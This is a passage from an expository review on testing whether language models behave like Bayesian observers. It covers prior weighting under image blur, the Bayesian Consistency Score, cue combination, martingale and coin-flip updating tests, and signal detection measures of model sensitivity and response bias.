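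GPT-5's result in the same study's rock-paper-scissors game shows that a comparison can decisively favour one model without ruling out another. The comparison selected a theory-of-mind model, which reasons about the opponent's next move to a certain depth, with a probability of 1.00. A more complex model, CHASE, in which the player revises its belief about the opponent's sophistication on every trial, fitted GPT-5's choices equally well before the penalty for complexity. Sohail and colleagues then used CHASE to analyse GPT-5's beliefs about its opponents, since the selected model does not provide trial-by-trial estimates of them. Parameter recovery was good to excellent for the winning models, but this only shows that the fit would find the right values if GPT-5 reasoned in that way.

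## Testing whether behaviour shifts as the model predicts

Observer models that fit one condition equally well can make different predictions when the stimulus changes. Suppose a static Bayesian observer fits a language model's answers with a prior weight of 0.3. The measurement variance must then be 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, times the prior variance. If blurring the images doubles the standard deviation of the measurement, this ratio rises fourfold to 1.71, and the prior weight becomes 1.71 / 2.71 = 0.63. The slope of the answers should therefore fall from 0.7 to 0.37. A subject that shrinks every reading by a fixed 30% would have the same slope of 0.7 on the sharp images, but would keep it on the blurred ones. If a separate measurement shows how much the blur reduces precision, the researcher has no parameter left to adjust.

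### Transfer to an unfamiliar stimulus

A shift in the predicted direction can have a simpler cause. People who receive feedback could learn by trial and error how far to trust each kind of stimulus, and store the results in something like a look-up table. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* by introducing a new stimulus partway through the experiment. Twenty-six people located a hidden octopus from a cloud of eight dots scattered around it. Black and white octopuses had different priors, one with a standard deviation of 1% of the screen's width and the other 2.5%. For three blocks of 300 trials, the dots had a standard deviation of 0.6% or 3%. In the last two blocks, some clouds had a standard deviation of 6%.

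A Bayesian observer should trust the widest clouds less from the start. With the wider prior, an observer that averages the eight dots should give the average a weight of 0.85 when their standard deviation is 3% and 0.58 when it is 6%. An observer using a look-up table would need further feedback, because the table has no entry for the new clouds. The participants did not give the new clouds significantly less weight than the 3% ones. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the two priors differed in spread. These participants reduced the weight, but it stayed well above the ideal.

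Transfer seems to depend on how familiar the stimulus is. According to *Are we really Bayesian?*, studies found successful transfer when people knew the stimulus from everyday life, as with low visual contrast, or had encountered it earlier in training. Blurred images are probably familiar to a language model trained on large numbers of photographs. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* argues that training only weakly constrains what a model does with prompts unlike its training data, so Bayesian behaviour on familiar prompts need not extend to unfamiliar ones.

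### The Bayesian Consistency Score

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* tests for shifts with the Bayesian Consistency Score. Ma and colleagues fit the static Bayesian observer to a baseline condition and to five altered versions of that condition. In each altered version, the prior weight should rise because either the prior becomes more precise or the measurement becomes less precise.

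| Manipulation | What changes | Expected cause of the rise | Input used for the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal steering | The prompt calls the data noisy and tells the model to behave like a Bayesian observer | Stronger prior | Text and image |
| Numerical steering | The prompt gives the range of 10 earlier observations | Stronger prior | Text and image |
| Constant blur | Every image has the same blur | Weaker measurement | Image only |
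| Gradual blur | The blur increases from trial to trial | Weaker measurement | Image only |
| Longer history | The prompt lists 20 earlier trials | Stronger prior | Text and image |

A manipulation scores +1 if the fitted prior weight rises or stays the same, and −1 if it falls. It scores 0 if the prior weight exceeds 0.9 under the manipulation, because the model is then almost ignoring a stimulus that is still informative. With five manipulations and three tasks (the duration task is excluded because it has no images), the total can range from −15 to 15. The scores below are the published ones, and the last column is their sum.

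| Language model | Line | Marker | Maze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
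| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the 15 signs were independent coin tosses, the total would average 0 with a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.9. GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick are roughly three standard deviations above zero. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are less than two above, and the other five are closer to zero. All nine totals are positive, with an average of 5.6, so there is probably a real tendency across the group, even though most of the individual totals are compatible with chance.

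This comparison needs two corrections, one that raises the standard deviation and one that lowers it. First, within each task, the two blur conditions share one baseline fit and the other three conditions share another. A baseline weight that happens to be too low therefore favours +1 in several comparisons at once, which raises the standard deviation to 4.8 if all the fits are equally noisy. Second, the totals include decimals, but a single set of fits can only give a whole number. The totals are therefore presumably averages over resampled data, and averaging makes large totals less likely by chance. With both corrections, the standard deviation is about 3.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are then slightly more than two standard deviations above zero, and the other five models still are not.

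Scores also vary a lot between tasks. Qwen 2.5 VL 32B gets the maximum score on the marker task but −2.0 on the line task, so it would be wrong to call it Bayesian or non-Bayesian overall. The nine models average 2.9 on the marker task, 1.7 on the line task and 1.1 on the maze task.

### Weaknesses of the score

The score uses only the sign of the shift, so a rise in prior weight from 0.30 to 0.31 counts as much as one from 0.30 to 0.63. Ma and colleagues chose this rule because the right size of shift depends on the language model. A model that reads images very accurately may need to adjust only slightly when they are blurred. This is a fair reason not to compare raw shifts between models, but researchers could predict the right shift for each model from its own errors on sharp and blurred images.

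For the longer history, the correct shift may be tiny. If an observer knows how widely the stimuli are spread but has to estimate their centre from n earlier trials, its prior variance is 1 + 1/n times the variance of the stimuli. Going from 10 trials to 20 reduces this factor from 1.10 to 1.05, which would raise a prior weight of 0.28 only to 0.29. Random error in the fits could easily reverse the sign of the measured shift.

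Counting no change as consistent is a more serious problem. Exact ties can occur even with noisy answers, because the static observer cannot have a negative prior weight. If a language model's answers have a slope of 1 or slightly more in both conditions, the best-fitting prior weight is 0 both times, and the model scores +1 without having shifted. Accurate models have slopes close to 1, so they are the most likely to benefit. This could partly explain GPT-5 Mini's high total and the link that Ma and colleagues report between accuracy and the score.

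The verbal prompt is the weakest of the five tests because it tells the language model to behave like a Bayesian observer and take prior and likelihood into account. A model that knows the textbook description of such an observer could comply by shifting its answers toward the middle. Bose's conformity study showed that naming an experiment can strongly change a model's answers. Without this condition, the score would range only from −12 to 12. The numerical prompt has a milder version of the same problem. Supplying a range greatly weakened the evidence for sequential behaviour, and a deliberately misleading range, which the score does not include, increased the errors. The models evidently use numbers from the prompt, but so would an observer that trusted the prompt.

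The score, rescaled so that −15 becomes 0 and 15 becomes 1, also makes up a third of the overall BayesBench result. A model whose prior weight moves at random would get 0.5 on this component, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gets 0.52.

### Other rules that would pass

A subject can pass both blur tests without ever combining a reading with a prior. For example, it might report the marker's exact position when it can read the image and answer 0.5 when it can't. If it fails to read 20% of the sharp images, its average answers have a slope of 0.8, and fitting the static observer gives a prior weight of 0.2. If blur raises the failure rate to 40%, the fitted weight rises to 0.4. A histogram of its answers would reveal this strategy by showing a cluster at 0.5.

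A language model could also pass this test by following a rule such as "stay near the middle when the image looks poor", or by forcing its answers into whatever range the prompt mentions. Training could teach more complex habits. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes training language models to imitate the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model. Successful imitation would not by itself show whether a language model had learned to infer or had learned which answers go with which inputs.

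Ma and colleagues concede that more complicated heuristics, such as switching between rules, may better fit the answers in an unchanging condition, but they argue that changes between conditions reveal more than such fits. This is right about the linear observer, because nothing in that model makes its slope depend on blur. The argument is less convincing for rules that themselves respond to blur, because they never use the score to compare the Bayesian observer with such a rule.

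Barua and colleagues make that comparison for conflicts between text and images. They tested the rule that follows the more confident source and an observer that gives the evidence from each source its full weight. The full-weight observer explained 48% to 72% of the variance in the four models' preferences, compared with 69% to 86% when the two weights were free. Adding an interaction, in which the effect of the text depends on the strength of the image evidence, barely improved the fit. The fitted weights also predicted preferences under new kinds of degradation without refitting. These results are much better evidence for additive combination than a count of signs, though the need for free weights means that the models were not ideal observers.

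### Combining two sources

Cue combination offers a sharper test because the researcher can measure the reliability of each source separately. Suppose two independent readings of the same quantity, x₁ and x₂, are right on average and have variances σ₁² and σ₂². A weighted average a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂ is also right on average, and its variance is

V(a) = a²σ₁² + (1 − a)²σ₂²

The variance is smallest where its derivative, 2aσ₁² − 2(1 − a)σ₂², equals zero. Solving for a gives

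a = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each reading gets a weight in proportion to its precision, as in the Bayesian observer, with a second measurement in place of the prior. Substituting this weight into V gives the variance of the combined estimate:

σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The variance of the combined estimate is always smaller than either variance alone. When the two variances are equal, it is half of either one, which reduces the standard deviation by 29%. The theory predicts both the weights and this improvement in precision. A subject that follows one source at random on each trial can have the right average weights, but it won't become more precise.

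Ernst and Banks (2002) tested both predictions in people. Four volunteers judged which of two raised bars, each about 55 mm tall, was taller. The bars were presented one after the other for a second each. The volunteers saw them as three-dimensional dot patterns in a mirror and felt them between thumb and index finger through two force-feedback devices. To make vision less reliable, the researchers randomly displaced the dots in depth by up to 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 3 cm step between bar and background.

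They first measured each sense alone. The threshold was the difference in height at which participants correctly called a bar taller on 84% of trials. It was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch and rose from 4% to 20% for vision as the noise increased. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so the predicted weight for vision without noise is

0.085² / (0.04² + 0.085²) = 0.82

With the most noise it is only 0.15. The combined threshold should be 3.6% without noise and 7.8% with the most noise, in both cases slightly lower than the threshold for the more reliable sense alone.

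In the main experiment, one of the bars had a seen height and a felt height that differed by up to 6 mm. The weights were calculated from the height of an ordinary bar that seemed equal to it. If the bar looked 58 mm tall, felt 52 mm tall and seemed equal to an ordinary bar of 56.8 mm, vision had a weight of (56.8 − 52) / (58 − 52) = 0.8. Both the weights and the thresholds were close to the predictions. Participants received no feedback and did not notice the conflicts. The noise level also changed randomly from trial to trial. Together, these facts imply that participants must have adjusted the weights within a single presentation.

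The conflicts never exceeded 11% of the height, and Ernst and Banks expected that people might discount one sense if the conflict were larger. They also noted that the brain does not need to calculate variances. If groups of neurons respond to a range of heights, noise spreads their activity out, and multiplying the patterns from the two senses automatically produces the right weighting. So even this unusually successful quantitative prediction does not establish how the brain combines the senses.

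### Cue combination in language models

BayesBench gives each language model text and an image together, then compares its error with the error of a weighted average of its separate text and image answers. Efficiency is the weighted average's error divided by the language model's error, so it is above 1 when the language model is more accurate. Ma and colleagues calculated the weighted average in two ways. One weights the answers by the inverse of their variance. The other first rescales each set of answers to match the true values and also allows for correlated errors. On the line task, many of the language models gave the image less weight when it was blurred, as they should.

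GPT-5 Mini combined its sources poorly, most obviously on the maze task, where its relative error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images. If the errors are independent and right on average, the best weight for the image is

0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²) = 0.0001 / 0.0401 ≈ 0.0025

The image is almost worthless once the text is available, and even a small weight on it is costly, as the next table shows.

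| Weight on image | Combined error | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Mini cannot reduce the image's weight far enough. The same inefficiency could also arise if the model occasionally switched strategies, skipping the calculation from the text and relying on the image. If it did this on 1% of trials and used the text on the rest, its error would be √(0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.2²), or 0.022, the same as with a constant image weight of 0.10. Individual errors would distinguish the two explanations, since switching produces many nearly perfect answers and a few large mistakes.

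Llama-4 Maverick did better than the benchmark, which is possible because the benchmark is optimal only among weighted averages of the two separate answers. A model that sees both inputs can use details that neither answer preserves, or rely on the text for some stimuli and the image for others. Ma and colleagues favour a non-linear explanation because a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the model's answers to both inputs from its separate answers better than a linear formula did. A random forest is much more flexible than a linear formula, so the comparison supports this explanation only if the advantage holds on new trials.

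A linear Bayesian observer could beat the benchmark too. Suppose the prior has a precision of 3 and the text and image readings each have a precision of 7. With either source alone, the prior's weight is 3/10 = 0.30. With both, it should drop to 3/17, or about 0.18. Averaging the two separate answers leaves it at 0.30, because each answer already includes the prior. The observer's mean squared error is 1/17, or about 0.059, compared with 0.065 for the average. Its efficiency, as a ratio of root mean squared errors, is therefore about 1.05. An efficiency slightly above 1 does not require non-linear processing.

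The benchmark's measure of reliability is also questionable. In the uncalibrated version, the weights come from the variance of the language model's answers, but answers vary partly because the stimuli do. If the stimuli have a standard deviation of 0.2, a subject that reads the text perfectly gives text answers with a variance of 0.04. If it also moves every image estimate halfway to the middle, its image answers have a variance of only 0.01. Inverse-variance weighting would then give the image a weight of 0.8, although the text answers contain no errors. The variance of repeated answers to one stimulus would not be much better, because it depends on the temperature. Ernst and Banks avoided this problem by measuring discrimination. Shrinking all estimates toward the middle reduces the noise and the difference between the estimates for two stimuli by the same factor, so the threshold stays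 the same.

Xie and Alanwar instead estimated reliability from the errors each model made when given only one source. In their marker task, the average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, compared with 0.15 to 0.54 for an ideal observer. Idefics3-8B and Phi-4-multimodal, which read the ruler least accurately, fell furthest short of the ideal. Without the ruler, five models gave the image weights of 0.00 to 0.07, compared with an ideal of 0.02 to 0.20. Models can therefore shift in the right direction, as the consistency score requires, and still combine the sources badly.

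### The martingale test

In magnitude estimation, researchers have to infer both the prior and the precision of the reading. Sequences of coin flips remove part of this uncertainty, since probability theory specifies how each flip should change an observer's expectation. For an observer that begins with all biases of the coin equally likely, the probability of heads after k heads in n flips is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

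After three heads and one tail it is 4/6, or 0.667. Now suppose the observer imagines another flip. With probability 2/3 the flip is heads and the estimate rises to 5/7, and with probability 1/3 it is tails and the estimate falls to 4/7. The average of the two is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

Imagined data contain no new information, so they should not change the estimate on average. This is the martingale property, and every Bayesian observer that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant must have it.

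*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this property on six language models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the prompt listed 50 flips of a coin with a 30, 50 or 70% chance of heads, and the model generated the next 25 or 100. In other tasks, the models continued series of 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, or lists recording whether each of 80 patients had a symptom and a disease. The researchers checked whether the average outcome drifted along the continuation and whether earlier outcomes predicted later changes. For comparison, they ran the same checks on continuations from a Bayesian model.

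With short continuations, most of the language models behaved like the Bayesian model in the coin task, but GPT-4 deviated from it for two of the three coins. Deviations became more common with long continuations. In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, and GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated in the patient task. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian.

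Long continuations are a hard test because mistakes accumulate. If a language model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has a 22% chance of making at least one over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. The researchers therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their results matter mostly as a demonstration of the method.

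### Learning from coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from small open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, which avoids sampling noise. Across 50 wordings, every model began with a bias toward heads. Models without instruction tuning (the further training that teaches a model to follow requests) still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% when the prompt stated the coin's true bias. Example flips helped more than stating the bias. Three improved the estimates considerably, although even 100 did not remove the error completely.

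In the main test of updating, the first 50 flips came from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the next 50 from a coin with a 25% chance. The researchers fitted an observer that keeps a count α for heads and β for tails. After every flip, it multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ and adds 1 to the count for the observed outcome. Its estimate of the chance of heads is α / (α + β). With γ = 1, it is the ordinary Bayesian observer for an unchanging coin and weights all flips equally, while a lower γ gives older flips less weight.

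The difference is large after a change. Ten flips after the switch, the ordinary observer would still estimate a 66% chance of heads in a typical sequence, while one with γ = 0.88 would have come down to 39%. The ordinary observer did not explain the models' behaviour, but the forgetful one sometimes fitted almost perfectly. The fitted values of γ differed widely:

| Language model | γ | Effective number of flips |
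|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

The last column is 1 / (1 − γ), the total that the two counts approach after many flips. Gupta and colleagues describe the updates as Bayesian over a short time horizon and attribute most deviations to poor priors. That description is generous for half of these models, which effectively count two flips or fewer and so mostly repeat the latest flips, however much evidence the prompt contains. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning shortens the horizon, which holds for Llama and Gemma but not for Mistral.

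Once the counts have settled, the forgetful observer follows

new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest outcome

where heads is 1 and tails is 0. This is a running average with a learning rate of 1 − γ, the same simple rival that a settled Kalman filter has in magnitude estimation. The good fit shows that the models give recent flips more weight. It does not show that they hold a distribution over possible biases of the coin.

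### Why the two tests can disagree

The forgetful observer also helps explain how the two studies could reach opposite conclusions. Let S be its total count and p its estimate, so that α = pS. If it imagines the next flip according to its own estimate, its average new estimate is

(γpS + p) / (γS + 1) = p

The estimate stays the same on average for any γ. An observer that remembers only two flips therefore has the martingale property, although it is far from the Bayesian answer for an unchanging coin. Conversely, a language model could update sensibly on real flips but drift when it reads its own output. The martingale test checks whether a model's predictions agree with each other, while the coin-flip study checks whether they respond roughly correctly to the data.

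Another test by Falck and colleagues is better at detecting forgetting. A Bayesian observer becomes more certain of the coin's bias as it sees more flips, but a forgetful observer stops becoming more certain once its memory is full. Uncertainty fell more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than it would for a Bayesian observer, which is compatible with forgetting. GPT-3 and Mistral-7B were closer to the Bayesian rate.

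### Later tests of belief updating

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the martingale test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question many times, with the earlier answers in the context, and calculated the probability of every option directly. The probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting the sequence of answers with five drawn independently from the same model removed much of the drift.

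A model's probabilities can be stable without being accurate. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% when the researchers used its long series of repeated answers without a starting list. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient, because a subject that assigns the same probabilities whatever the evidence also has it.

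*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model can violate the martingale property and still predict almost optimally. This is plausible, since a small dependence on order may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the property to evaluate reasoning about open questions, by checking whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will change. If confident models reliably become more confident, something other than new evidence is causing the change.

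Other studies compare each update with the update Bayes' rule prescribes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces a coefficient for how closely the two match and finds higher values in larger and more capable models from five families. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) calculates a version of this coefficient as a correlation and reports that updating deteriorates over long interactions. A correlation ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that always updates half as much as it should can score a perfect 1. The Bayesian Consistency Score has a more severe form of the same flaw. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) combines tests of internal consistency with problems that have a known correct answer, and finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context.

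Some methods assume that models update in a Bayesian way, so their results also depend on whether models do. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, asked GPT-4 to predict how long a man of a given age would live, drew a new age at random between 1 and the prediction, and asked again. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds for each question. If every answer is a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, the predictions converge on the model's prior. The results resembled human priors for quantities such as lifespans, which is some evidence that the method works. But a model that follows some other rule would also settle into a stable pattern of answers, and the chain alone would not show whether that pattern was a prior.

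## Separating sensitivity from response bias

In many experiments, a language model chooses between two answers instead of giving a number. Its choices depend both on how well it can tell the two cases apart and on how readily it gives each answer. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, measures these two factors separately.

### Two distributions and a threshold

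Suppose half the images in a set contain a faint marker, and the subject has to say whether each image contains one. The theory assumes that every image gives the subject some amount of evidence x. For images without a marker, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For images with a marker, the curve has the same width but a mean of d′. The curves overlap, so some images without a marker produce more evidence than some images with one. The subject answers "yes" whenever x exceeds a threshold k.

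A "yes" to an image with a marker is a hit, and a "yes" to an empty image is a false alarm. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA are the areas of the two curves above the threshold:

H = Φ(d′ − k) and FA = Φ(−k)

Here Φ is the same function as in the psychometric function. If z is its inverse, then z(H) = d′ − k and z(FA) = −k. Subtracting removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

This is the subject's sensitivity, the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, k − d′/2, which equals

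c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A positive c means the subject is biased against answering "yes". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for yes/no tasks and other common tasks.

A hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 have z values of 0.84 and −0.52. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.37 and the criterion is about −0.16, a slight preference for "yes". In the next table, d′ stays at 1.37 and only the criterion changes.

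| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 95% | 62% | 66% |
| −0.16 | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| +1.00 | 38% | 5% | 66% |

The subjects with criteria of −1 and +1 have the same accuracy and sensitivity, but the subject at −1 should say "yes" less often and the subject at +1 should say it more often.

An extreme criterion can also be good inference. At evidence x, the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two curves is d′(x − d′/2). If a share p of the images contain a marker, a Bayesian observer adds the log prior odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and answers "yes" when the total is positive. Its criterion is therefore

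c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

If only 20% of the images contain a marker, this gives 1.39 / 1.37, or about 1.01. The conservative subject in the last row would then be right on 84% of trials, compared with 75% for a neutral one. So a prior shifts the criterion in a yes/no task, whereas it pulls numerical estimates toward its mean. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this in language models by telling them what share of a set of texts an AI had written. Base models shifted their log-odds by less than the stated change in prior odds, while most models with further training shifted them by more.

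### Perfect scores and negative scores

The formulas fail when a subject makes no mistakes on one kind of trial, because z(1) is infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, replaces the hit rate with (hits + ½) / (n + 1), where n is the number of trials with a signal. A subject that detects every signal then gets a z value of 1.69 after 10 trials, 2.58 after 100 and 3.29 after 1,000, so its d′ rises with the number of trials even if its behaviour stays the same.

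Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, ran into this ceiling when they tested whether six Gemma and Llama models could tell their own words from a user's. On each trial the model either received a word pair or invented the second word itself, and then judged where that word had come from. In the first experiment, the models recognised every word they had invented, since it was still in the context. Treating those words as signals, the corrected hit rate was about 0.997 for every model, with a z value of 2.75. That leaves

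d′ = 2.75 − z(FA) and c = −½ [2.75 + z(FA)]

Both measures now depend only on false alarms, so they can't separate sensitivity from bias. A model that labeled 5% of the user's words as its own would have a d′ of 4.4, and one that labeled half of them as its own would still have a d′ of 2.75. Ranjan and colleagues warn about this.

A second experiment avoided the ceiling on hits by delaying the source question until the model had worked through a whole list. Without feedback, most models had a d′ near zero. Llama 3.3 70B reached 2.28 with feedback on the shorter lists, but each run tested only five words of each kind, so a perfect run would score only 2.77.

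With feedback, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.95 on the shorter lists, meaning it labeled the user's words as its own more often than it did the words it had produced. A preference for one answer can't cause this, because it raises or lowers hits and false alarms together. As Laubrock points out, sensitivity below chance implies the evidence behind the answers points in the wrong direction.

### Temperature as a criterion

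Experimenters can shift a person's criterion with payoffs. If hits earn more and false alarms cost less, people say "yes" more often without getting better at the task. Temperature seems to offer similar control over a language model, because it changes the token probabilities without changing the scores they are computed from. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli registered the prediction that temperatures between 0.1 and 1.0 would shift the criterion without changing sensitivity.

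Cacioli tested Llama-3-8B, with and without instruction tuning, and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. Correct answers counted as signals and incorrect ones as noise, so sensitivity measured how well the log-probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It was expressed as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher log-probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

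The criterion moved as predicted, but sensitivity changed more than predicted. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and question set, compared with a predicted change of at most 0.016. Accuracy fell at the same time. For Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning, the AUC on one question set rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

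Temperature changes the answer that the log-probability is used to judge, so the analogy with payoffs fails. Discrimination can then improve as accuracy declines, as illustrated by three questions with invented probabilities, each with one right and one wrong answer.

| Question | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
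| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Near temperature zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, so it is right on A and B and wrong on C, for an accuracy of 67%. The wrong answer's probability, 0.8, lies between those of the two right answers, so the AUC is 0.5. At temperature 1, the model sometimes gives the less likely answer, and its accuracy falls to 57%. But many of the new errors have low probabilities, which makes them easy to recognise, so the AUC rises to 0.67 even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

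Log-probability also reflects how fluent an answer is. When Cacioli scored fixed texts, correct answers from the answer key did not score clearly higher than the model's own mistakes, but they were separated from randomly chosen incorrect answers by 1.7 to 3.4 standard deviations. The models carry some information about what is true, but the fluency of their own mistakes masks it.

The criterion in this study describes where the models' log-probabilities lay relative to thresholds from fixed bins that the researcher had set. This is different from a policy of the model, since the models never had to accept or reject their answers. The automatic scoring is another weakness, since a manual check found that it marked 30% of correct answers as wrong. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures equally because the same questions produce the same wordy answers, but that is hard to reconcile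 with the main finding that temperature changes the answers.

If a model instead gives a one-token "yes" or "no" to a fixed question, temperature behaves like response noise. Suppose the score for "yes" is 1 higher than the score for "no" on signal trials and 1 lower on noise trials. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 then cuts sensitivity from 1.23 to 0.62 and leaves the criterion at zero.

The evidence is mixed on whether instructions can move a criterion, though they seem a more natural way to do it. In Cacioli's study, prompts that asked for liberal or conservative answering barely moved the criterion, and the conservative prompt reduced sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the theory to refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. In that study, system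 prompts affected bias more than sensitivity.

### Unequal spread

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves have the same width. Cacioli found that correct answers varied more in log-probability than incorrect ones in every condition. If the widths are equal, a plot of z(H) against z(FA) is a line with a slope of 1. At temperature 1, the slope on one set of questions was 0.57 for Mistral, 0.63 for the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.78 for the untuned one. In studies of human recognition memory, the slope is typically about 0.80.

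With unequal widths, a change of criterion can look like a change of sensitivity. For example, if a subject's rates follow z(H) = 0.6 z(FA) + 1, the formula gives a d′ of 1.21 when the false-alarm rate is 30%, but 1.66 when the subject becomes more conservative and the rate drops to 5%. A measure that covers all criteria, such as the AUC, avoids this problem.

### An evidence scale computed by rule

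A criterion estimated from yes/no labels is relative to the mix of examples in the test, so criteria from different tests don't share a zero point. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* with FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about whether using a certain tool is a wise choice in a given situation. For example, a question may describe a very dry room and ask about using a humidifier.

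A rule computes both the right answer and the strength of the evidence. The state of the situation is an integer v, with the goal at 0. The tool has a direction δ, either +1 or −1, and a magnitude μ from 1 to 3. Using it moves the state to v + δμ, and the evidence score is the reduction in distance from the goal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is Yes when ΔU is above zero. For example, a blanket warms a person by 1 and an ice bath cools them by 2.

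| State | Tool | New state | ΔU | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold (−1) | Blanket | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Slightly cold (−1) | Ice bath | −3 | −2 | No |
| Very hot (+2) | Ice bath | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very hot (+2) | Blanket | +3 | −1 | No |
| Slightly hot (+1) | Ice bath | −1 | 0 | No |

Each tool in the first four rows appears with opposite answers, so the subject has to read the state as well as know what the tool does. Every situation has equal numbers of questions with Yes and No answers, and a simple classifier trained on the wording performed at chance.

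Two language models assigned the directions and magnitudes. A third, from a different developer, agreed exactly on only two thirds of the magnitudes in a sample and differed by one step on the rest. Simulated errors of this size hardly changed the ranking of models and made the models look more ready to act, so such errors can't explain the conservative criteria described below. There is no human baseline to compare these criteria with.

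Dong and colleagues put the questions to 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (ΔU − τ)))

The slope a is the sensitivity, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%, is the criterion. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B have nearly equal slopes, 0.58 and 0.57, but criteria of +0.14 and +2.68. The fitted curves give Yes-rates of 75% and 40% at a score of +2, and 22% and 6% at −2. Qwen3.5-27B makes fewer harmful choices but misses many more helpful ones.

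Repeating the test with a different random seed left 93% to 100% of the answers unchanged in the nine cases checked. The curve therefore mainly describes how answers differ between questions with the same score, rather than the trial-to-trial noise it describes in people.

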